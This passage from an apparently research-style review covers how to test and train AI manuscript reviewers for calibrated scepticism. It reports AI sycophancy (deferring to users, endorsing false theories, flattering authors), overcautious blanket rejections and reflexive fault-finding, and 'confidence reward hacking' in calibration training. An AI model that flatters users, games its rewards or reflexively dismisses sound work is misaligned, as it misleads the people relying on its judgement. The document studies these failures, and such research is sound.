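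More rhetorical explanations were no more misleading than plain ones. A crossed test that varies only boastful language could therefore miss the effect of a calm, well-explained argument for a false theory, so a version with such an argument would be worth adding.

### Matching human reviewers

Agreement with human reviewers is easy to measure, but human reviewers often disagree with one another. Żurawicki and colleagues found that agreement among people reviewing the same papers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS, both machine-learning conferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5's agreement with the human panels was 0.36 and 0.26, so by this measure it already matches human reviewers. Reviewers also miss the same errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference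 identified a planted flaw, so an assistant that missed it too would agree with the other 78 on that flaw.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) calls human agreement an imperfect gold standard, partly because it varies between venues. The problem is worse for radical work, because a test based on the judgments of astronomers in 1550 would have counted rejecting Copernicus as correct.

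For radical manuscripts, the labels should come from later events, such as a measurement, a checked proof or an error that the author admitted. *SoundnessBench* falls short because its main labels come from conference reviewers' soundness scores. Ho and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, though these judgements are also opinions. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

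### Deference or reasonable updating?

A test of deference shouldn't penalise an assistant for responding to new evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated deference from reasonable updating by giving models the same evidence in three settings. The prompt contained no opinion, or said that a named person believed an outcome would occur, or said "I believe" it would. Somebody else's opinion may be weak evidence, so a small change is reasonable. Replacing the name with "I" adds no evidence, so any further change is deference to the user:

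*deference = logit(p when the user believes it) − logit(p when a third person does)*

The Pander Score uses the same log-odds scale but compares more convinced users with less convinced ones, without a third person. The table shows how far the log-odds moved in *BASIL* when Atwell and colleagues asked each model directly for a probability. The models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

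| Model | Change for a third person's belief | Further change for the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models shifted significantly more when the user held the belief than when a third person did. The extra shift would take a probability of 50% to about 76% for the smallest Llama model, but only to 52% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini responded mostly to someone holding the belief, regardless of who, and a test without the third person would have counted its whole shift as sycophancy. But mentioning only one person's opinion may also hint at what the user thinks, so the third-person setting is not a perfectly neutral control.

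*BASIL* also checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a theory a 20% chance of being right before seeing a piece of evidence, and says the evidence would appear 60% of the time if the theory is right and 30% if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its new estimate should be

*(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 33%*

If the assistant says 50% after hearing that the user believes the theory, its estimate is 17 points higher than its own figures justify. This check doesn't require knowing whether the theory is right, so it could be useful for manuscripts whose claims can't be settled yet. But it can't show that the 20% was reasonable.

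Deference to the user can also hide a model's mistakes in responding to evidence. When GPT-4o-mini had moved too far in response to the evidence, the user's opinion increased its average error by about 10 percentage points. When it had moved too little, the same pressure reduced the error by about 10 points. Overall error hardly changed, even though the model deferred in both cases.

Atwell and colleagues tested mostly small models and used no scientific manuscripts. Someone who uploads a manuscript has usually written it and knows it better than a stranger picked from a list of names, so a fairer comparison would be between "the author believes this theory" and "I am the author, and I believe this theory". The tester could then reply to the assistant's review by simply insisting, making a bad argument or offering a valid correction, all in the same tone. Only the valid correction should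 change the assistant's estimate much.

### When confidence is evidence

An author's confidence can be informative if the wording reflects something the author knows and the reader doesn't. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* analysed 299 studies that other researchers had tried to replicate. Wording helped to predict which ones would replicate, even after accounting for study design, results and author characteristics. The language of the replicable studies tended to be confident, transparent and detailed, while that of the others was vaguer. A reader who can't check a study could reasonably give its wording some weight.

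A manuscript's wording is no longer a reliable sign of its quality when a chatbot chooses it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, drew on 2.1 million preprints and found that language model use had reversed the relationship between complex writing and the quality of a paper. They measured complexity rather than confidence, but a chatbot can write in either style on request.

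Reviewers should give tone very little weight when judging a revolutionary claim, even when the wording is the author's own. If 60% of sound manuscripts and 40% of unsound ones sounded confident, a confident tone would raise the odds that a manuscript is sound only from 1:999 to 1:666. A reviewer who then found a mistake in the central derivation would have no reason to keep even that small increase. Detail is more useful than tone because a prediction such as "the clocks will drift apart by three microseconds a day" gives others something to measure.

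In a crossed test, the tester assigns the tone, so it carries no information about soundness. A reviewer that favours the bold versions might still be applying a rule that works on real papers. To check this, the tester can tell the reviewer in some trials that an editor chose the tone by tossing a coin. If the bold versions still score higher in those trials, the rule's success on real papers doesn't justify the preference.

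### Where to find the manuscripts

Planted errors give the cleanest comparison, because the sound and unsound versions are otherwise identical. Zubeldia and colleagues used preprints that appeared after the knowledge cut-off of every model they tested, so no model could have learned about the papers in training. They also graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant, which shows how large a mistake must be before a reviewer notices it. But they acknowledge that their errors may not resemble the usual mix in real papers, and an ordinary paper with a planted error still differs from one that wrongly claims a paradigm shift. A tester could come closer to that case by planting the error in the premise on which the rest of the paper depends. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) moves in this direction by mapping each paper as a graph and using the graph to grade how serious an error is.

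Retracted papers contain real failures, but the reason for a retraction may not be visible in the text. *Nature* retracted a famous paper on superconductivity near room temperature partly because it misdescribed where the materials came from, which no reader could have discovered by checking the argument. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. They identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, so memory of retractions is less of a problem here than one might expect. In a follow-up, Thelwall asked the models whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 labelled 97% or more of the papers in every journal as containing them, so it would have looked like an excellent critic on a test made up only of retracted papers.

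Fringe archives such as viXra contain many revolutionary claims, but their papers can look different from mainstream ones. Kelk and Devine (2012) found that viXra papers averaged 1.1 authors, and that web links outside the reference list were a sign that a paper came from viXra. A model could therefore score well by recognising the format. Other tests have the same weakness. A simple program by Chen and colleagues, using only surface features, matched 67% of the human votes in one widely used comparison of chatbot answers, where guessing would match 50%. Before using a set of manuscripts, a tester should run a similar program and reformat the papers if it can separate the sound ones from the unsound.

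Collins and colleagues also anticipate the objection that some viXra papers may turn out to be right. A tester therefore can't label a paper unsound just because it appeared there. The tester has to find an actual error, such as the knot formula's wrong value for the fine-structure constant.

Vindicated papers have the opposite problem, because a model's training data may show that they turned out to be right. Models trained only on historical text avoid this. With current models, the tester can ask in a separate conversation who wrote the paper and what became of it, then drop any paper the model can identify. This won't catch every case, since a model may associate an idea with success without being able to name its source.

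Results verified after a model's training cut-off are the best test material, provided that the tester switches off web search. The mathematics of 2026 includes many such results. The 14 proofs that OpenAI repaired within days of their release could be especially useful, because the versions before and after the repair share an author, a subject and a style. The tester would have to leave out any repair that fixed only a minor slip. All these results will stop being suitable once the next generation of models has been trained on them. The material also favours claims that others can check within months, so it will contain few new foundations for physics.

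### Ten positive cases

Suppose a tester finds ten sound, truly radical manuscripts that the assistant has never seen. The table shows the 95% confidence intervals for the assistant's false dismissal rate, calculated with the usual formula, *p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*, and with the Wilson method, which works better for small samples.

| Sound manuscripts dismissed | Observed rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
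|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |

The usual formula for confidence intervals can give impossible negative rates, and after ten correct answers out of ten it implies that the assistant never makes a mistake. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that even with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

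A better statistical formula can't make up for testing too few manuscripts. An assistant that dismisses one of ten manuscripts might have a true dismissal rate as low as 2% or as high as 40%. If a second assistant dismisses the same manuscript and three others, the difference could still be chance, because three disagreements between equally good assistants would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. Running each manuscript through an assistant ten times gives 100 reviews but still only ten manuscripts. Bold and plain versions of the same manuscript don't count as separate manuscripts either.

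Unsound manuscripts are much easier to find than sound ones. If an assistant approves 20 out of 200, the Wilson interval for its false endorsement rate is 7% to 15%. A developer will therefore detect small improvements in false endorsement but could mistake a large rise in false dismissals for chance. Tuning an assistant on these results could easily make it too dismissive without the developer noticing.

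To be reasonably sure that an assistant's false dismissal rate is below 5%, a tester would need to see it dismiss none of about 60 sound manuscripts. There haven't been 60 recent scientific revolutions, so testers can add smaller upsets, such as a counterexample to a conjecture that most experts believed or an experiment that overturned one assumption in a subfield, and report them separately from the ten. An assistant that dismisses many of these smaller upsets would probably also dismiss a sound manuscript that claims a paradigm shift, and one that does well on them still might.

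## How can calibrated scepticism be trained?

To stop an assistant from flattering authors, a developer needs to know which part of its training caused it. Recent evidence suggests that earlier stages of training are at least as responsible as human preferences, which most researchers blamed for several years.

### Where deference comes from

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. The model learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and then to give answers that raters prefer. In the third stage, raters typically compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developer rewards the chat model for answers that the preference model scores highly.

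*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 of these comparisons. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the answers on 23 features, then calculated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

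They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

Training can greatly amplify such a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) includes a simple case in which a model drafts several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that a fifth of the drafts endorse a false theory and that the reward model always scores those highest. A single draft endorses the theory 20% of the time, but the highest-scoring of eight does so 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If the reward model always preferred the correction, the same selection would almost eliminate endorsements.

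Preferences cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when this reward training began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) traced the behaviour through the training of three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The table shows sycophancy scores in per cent on three tests. In order, they test whether the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, agrees with the user's opinion, and flatters someone who asks for personal advice.

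| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
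| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

By the end of training on example conversations, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions. It came after preference training, when the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

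These results don't completely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. SmolLM3 already agreed with 91.8% of opinions before preference training, so its score had little room to rise. In all three model families, the answers that raters preferred were also more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. Large commercial models had written a sizeable part of the example conversations, and may have passed on what they learned from their own preference training.

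Raters' preference for agreeable answers is also weaker than the older account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three sets of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, the winner was more agreeable than the loser 28% of the time, less agreeable 20% of the time and equally agreeable otherwise. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, which makes much of it reasonable. But when users made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2 in a set collected to study diverse values.

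Many developers now use AI judges in place of some human raters, but a judge's instructions can still reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring guides for 20 virtues. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each guide and on its opposite. Models trained for a virtue agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for its opposite. The researchers had picked virtues likely to cause this problem, and 20 random ones had no consistent effect. A developer who wants to reward a manuscript assistant for being "supportive" should therefore read the scoring guide before training.

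### Four remedies and where researchers have tested them

| Remedy | Tested on | Opposite failure it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the same answer across framings | Multiple-choice questions and short arithmetic problems | Ignoring an author's valid correction |
| Rewarding honest probabilities | Factual questions and mathematics problems | Giving every radical claim a probability near zero |
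| Training on planted flaws | False theorems | Finding a fault in every paper |
| Learning from experts' ratings or from citations | Short hypotheses, and titles with abstracts | Preferring familiar or popular ideas |

None of these tests involved reviewing a whole manuscript. The nearest evidence comes from *ProReviewer*, which trained a small model for reviewing in general. The model still missed most planted errors.

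### The same answer whatever the framing

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts. One contains only the question, and the other adds something irrelevant, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The developer records the model's answer to the plain prompt and trains it to give that answer to both. A variant called activation consistency training trains the model to have similar internal activity on both prompts, rather than to give the same answer. For manuscripts, the plain prompt could be a soberly written paper, and the other could add a promise to revolutionise the field or an author's remark that the work took three years.

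In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) measured how often models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Training the models on their own written answers raised the rate from 67.8% to 79.5% for Gemma 3 27B and from 86.0% to 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90.3% to 89.1%, but it fell to 66.4% when the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5.

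In the invented crossed test from the previous section, successful consistency training would make the model score each bold version the same as its plain version. The gap between sound and unsound bold papers would grow from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The gap between sound and unsound plain papers would stay at 1.5, because the model would have learned to ignore the framing but not to follow a derivation better.

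The method also assumes that the answer to the plain prompt is a good one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which users correctly worked out a greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training on words raised sycophancy by a further 10 points on average, and consistency training on internal activity raised it by 19. Across the seven consistency methods tested, only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy.

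The two studies are compatible because consistency training spread the behaviour the models already had. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered plain questions well, while Africa and Mani started with models that had a bad habit. Africa and Mani also found almost no average change in Llama models that had already been through ordinary assistant training, so the risk for released assistants may be small. But the AI reviewers of 2025 gave weak papers high scores even without an enthusiastic author, and consistency training on such reviews would make the inflated scores uniform.

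Training could also make an assistant stubborn. If the training pairs include well-argued objections and the model must always repeat its first answer, it will learn to ignore good arguments. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that models might learn to disregard too much, and their tests were not exhaustive. A developer could guard against this by adding conversations in which the author is right and the assistant has to change its verdict.

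### Rewards that make honesty pay

Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess that happens to be right scores as much as a careful judgement. A developer can change this by also asking the model how probable it is that its answer is right, and subtracting that probability's Brier score from the reward.

Suppose an assistant has good reason to think a theory has a 30% chance of being right. The table shows the average penalty for each probability the assistant might report. The last column uses the difference between the probability and the outcome without squaring it.

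| Reported probability | Average Brier penalty | Average unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the Brier penalty, the assistant does best by reporting 30%. Under the unsquared penalty, it does best by claiming to be certain that the theory is wrong. If *p* is the true chance and *q* the reported one, the average Brier penalty is

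*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

The assistant can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A rule with this property is called strictly proper, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that the Brier score is one. The score penalises excessive doubt as much as excessive belief, so it is a natural choice for anyone worried about false dismissals.

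*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines this penalty with the usual point for a right answer. A model then earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its honest confidence. If that answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but an honest 50% guess earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model can gain by being wrong on purpose.

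Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. The model's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.50, which is chance), so it had not simply learned to lower every probability.

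*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a side effect called "confidence reward hacking", in which models exploit the way a reward combines correctness with confidence.

Training is harder for revolutionary claims because so few of them are sound. If good evidence raises a manuscript's chance of being sound to 9% and the assistant still reports 0%, its average squared-error penalty is only 0.09², or about 0.008, higher than if it had reported 9%. Training on a realistic mix would therefore do little to teach it to notice the exceptions. As in testing, a developer can include many more sound manuscripts and tell the assistant what share are sound. That share should vary during training. But to calculate the reward, the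 developer also has to know whether each manuscript is sound, and few proposed foundations of physics have been settled either way. If the developer used conference decisions instead, the assistant would learn to predict reviewers' decisions.

### Training on planted flaws

Developers can easily create training examples by planting errors, because they know where each error is and can reward the model for finding it. BrokenMath tested models on false theorems and also trained one on similar examples. The trained model accepted fewer false statements, but it still accepted some.

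Whether this produces a good critic or a compulsive one depends on the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the model gains *g* points for naming a real flaw and loses *c* points for an objection that is wrong. It should then raise an objection whenever the chance that the flaw is real exceeds

*c / (g + c)*

If false alarms carry no penalty, the model does best by objecting to everything. If the penalty is a quarter of the reward for finding a real flaw, the model should object only when it thinks the flaw is at least 20% likely to be real. If the penalty equals the reward, that threshold rises to 50%. The training set therefore needs clean papers, or the model will never be penalised for a false alarm. But a published paper that looks clean may contain an error nobody has noticed, and penalising the model for finding it would teach the model not to report real errors. Papers whose main result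 other people have checked, such as a proof with a Lean certificate, are safer to use.

Planted flaws are mostly local, so a model that becomes excellent at finding sign errors in equations may learn nothing about recognising theories that fail as a whole. It may also learn to detect traces of the editing instead of the error.

### Learning from experts and from citations

A developer can also train a reward model directly on scientists' judgements. Bao and colleagues used ratings from their survey of preprint authors. They paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, and trained a Qwen3-14B model to score the higher-rated one above the other, by a larger margin when the ratings were further apart.

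The biology version agreed with the scientist on which hypothesis was more novel in 69% of pairs, more feasible in 62% and more likely to be true in 67%. The best existing reward model agreed in 49% to 55% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The trained models did up to 27% better than the strongest alternatives. Bao and colleagues also point out that their models beat the 61% agreement between independent reviewers at 46 conferences, but the comparison is loose because those reviewers were scoring whole papers rather than single hypotheses.

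A model trained on these ratings may inherit the scientists' preference for probable ideas close to their own work. The scientists also judge probability from within the current framework. How much this matters depends on which rating a developer uses. Models trained only on novelty ratings did no better than chance at predicting feasibility, so the two ratings measure different things, and a developer could reward novelty separately instead of copying the scientists' overall preference. Bao and colleagues warn that the model reflects current taste and will need recalibrating as fields change.

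Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of ratings. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. They then trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 (81.6%). It did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training period, so it had not simply memorised which papers were highly cited.

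Citation counts are a flawed signal for training a model to judge papers. Papers with bolder abstracts tend to be cited more, so a judge that sees only abstracts could learn to favour boldness. Highly novel papers gather citations slowly at first, so a judge trained on recent papers could also learn to underrate them. Tong and colleagues call what their model has learned "scientific taste". It may help an author guess which project will attract attention, but it is close to useless for deciding whether a new foundation for physics is right.

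### Have released models overcorrected?

Most tests of sycophancy count only one kind of failure, so a developer could improve an assistant's score by making it disagreeable. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures two kinds. A simulated user presses a model to agree over ten turns, and a judge then scores the conversation. One score covers unwarranted agreement and praise. The other covers whether the model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances, and a model that fails on this score was, roughly, cold.

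Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most sycophantic, failing 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. With a prompt that put accuracy first, it failed only 7.4% of them, but its coldness failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The same prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and raised its coldness rate from 0.9% to 15.5%. Grok 4.6 was cold in 26.4% of cases even without the prompt, and had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight.

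A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, largely avoided the trade-off. It cut Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's to 8.2%, with almost no coldness. The researchers had tuned this prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also advise developers not to train on *FIGS*, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge.

Coldness is different from false dismissal, since a reviewer's tone doesn't determine whether its verdict is right. But Pulipaka and colleagues also tested for something closer to false dismissal. In some scenarios, the user produced good evidence, such as a colleague's verified admission, and the model should have changed its mind. No model refused to do so in any of the 16 runs, even with the accuracy prompt. This is encouraging, although a verified admission is much easier to assess than an unfamiliar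 derivation.

The clearest cases of overcorrection come from models judging research. For example, GPT-5.4 issued blanket rejections in *SoundnessBench*, and Gemma 3 found fault with ordinary published papers. Because the prompts asked for strictness or for errors, these results show how easily a user can elicit reflexive criticism, but they don't show that training has made it the default.

### What developers say they want

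AI developers have published guidelines against both flattery and automatic deference to the consensus. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks the model to follow the evidence with calibrated uncertainty, even when this conflicts with official scientific bodies, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has included a rule against sycophancy since 2025. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its position merely to agree.

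OpenAI's rule is close to the goal of consistency training, and Anthropic's allows that a theory most physicists reject may be correct. But these rules only state aims, and a developer that measures only flattery could miss a rise in false dismissals. Publishing the rates of flattery and false dismissal for the same model and prompt, with the number of sound radical manuscripts in the test, would be more informative.
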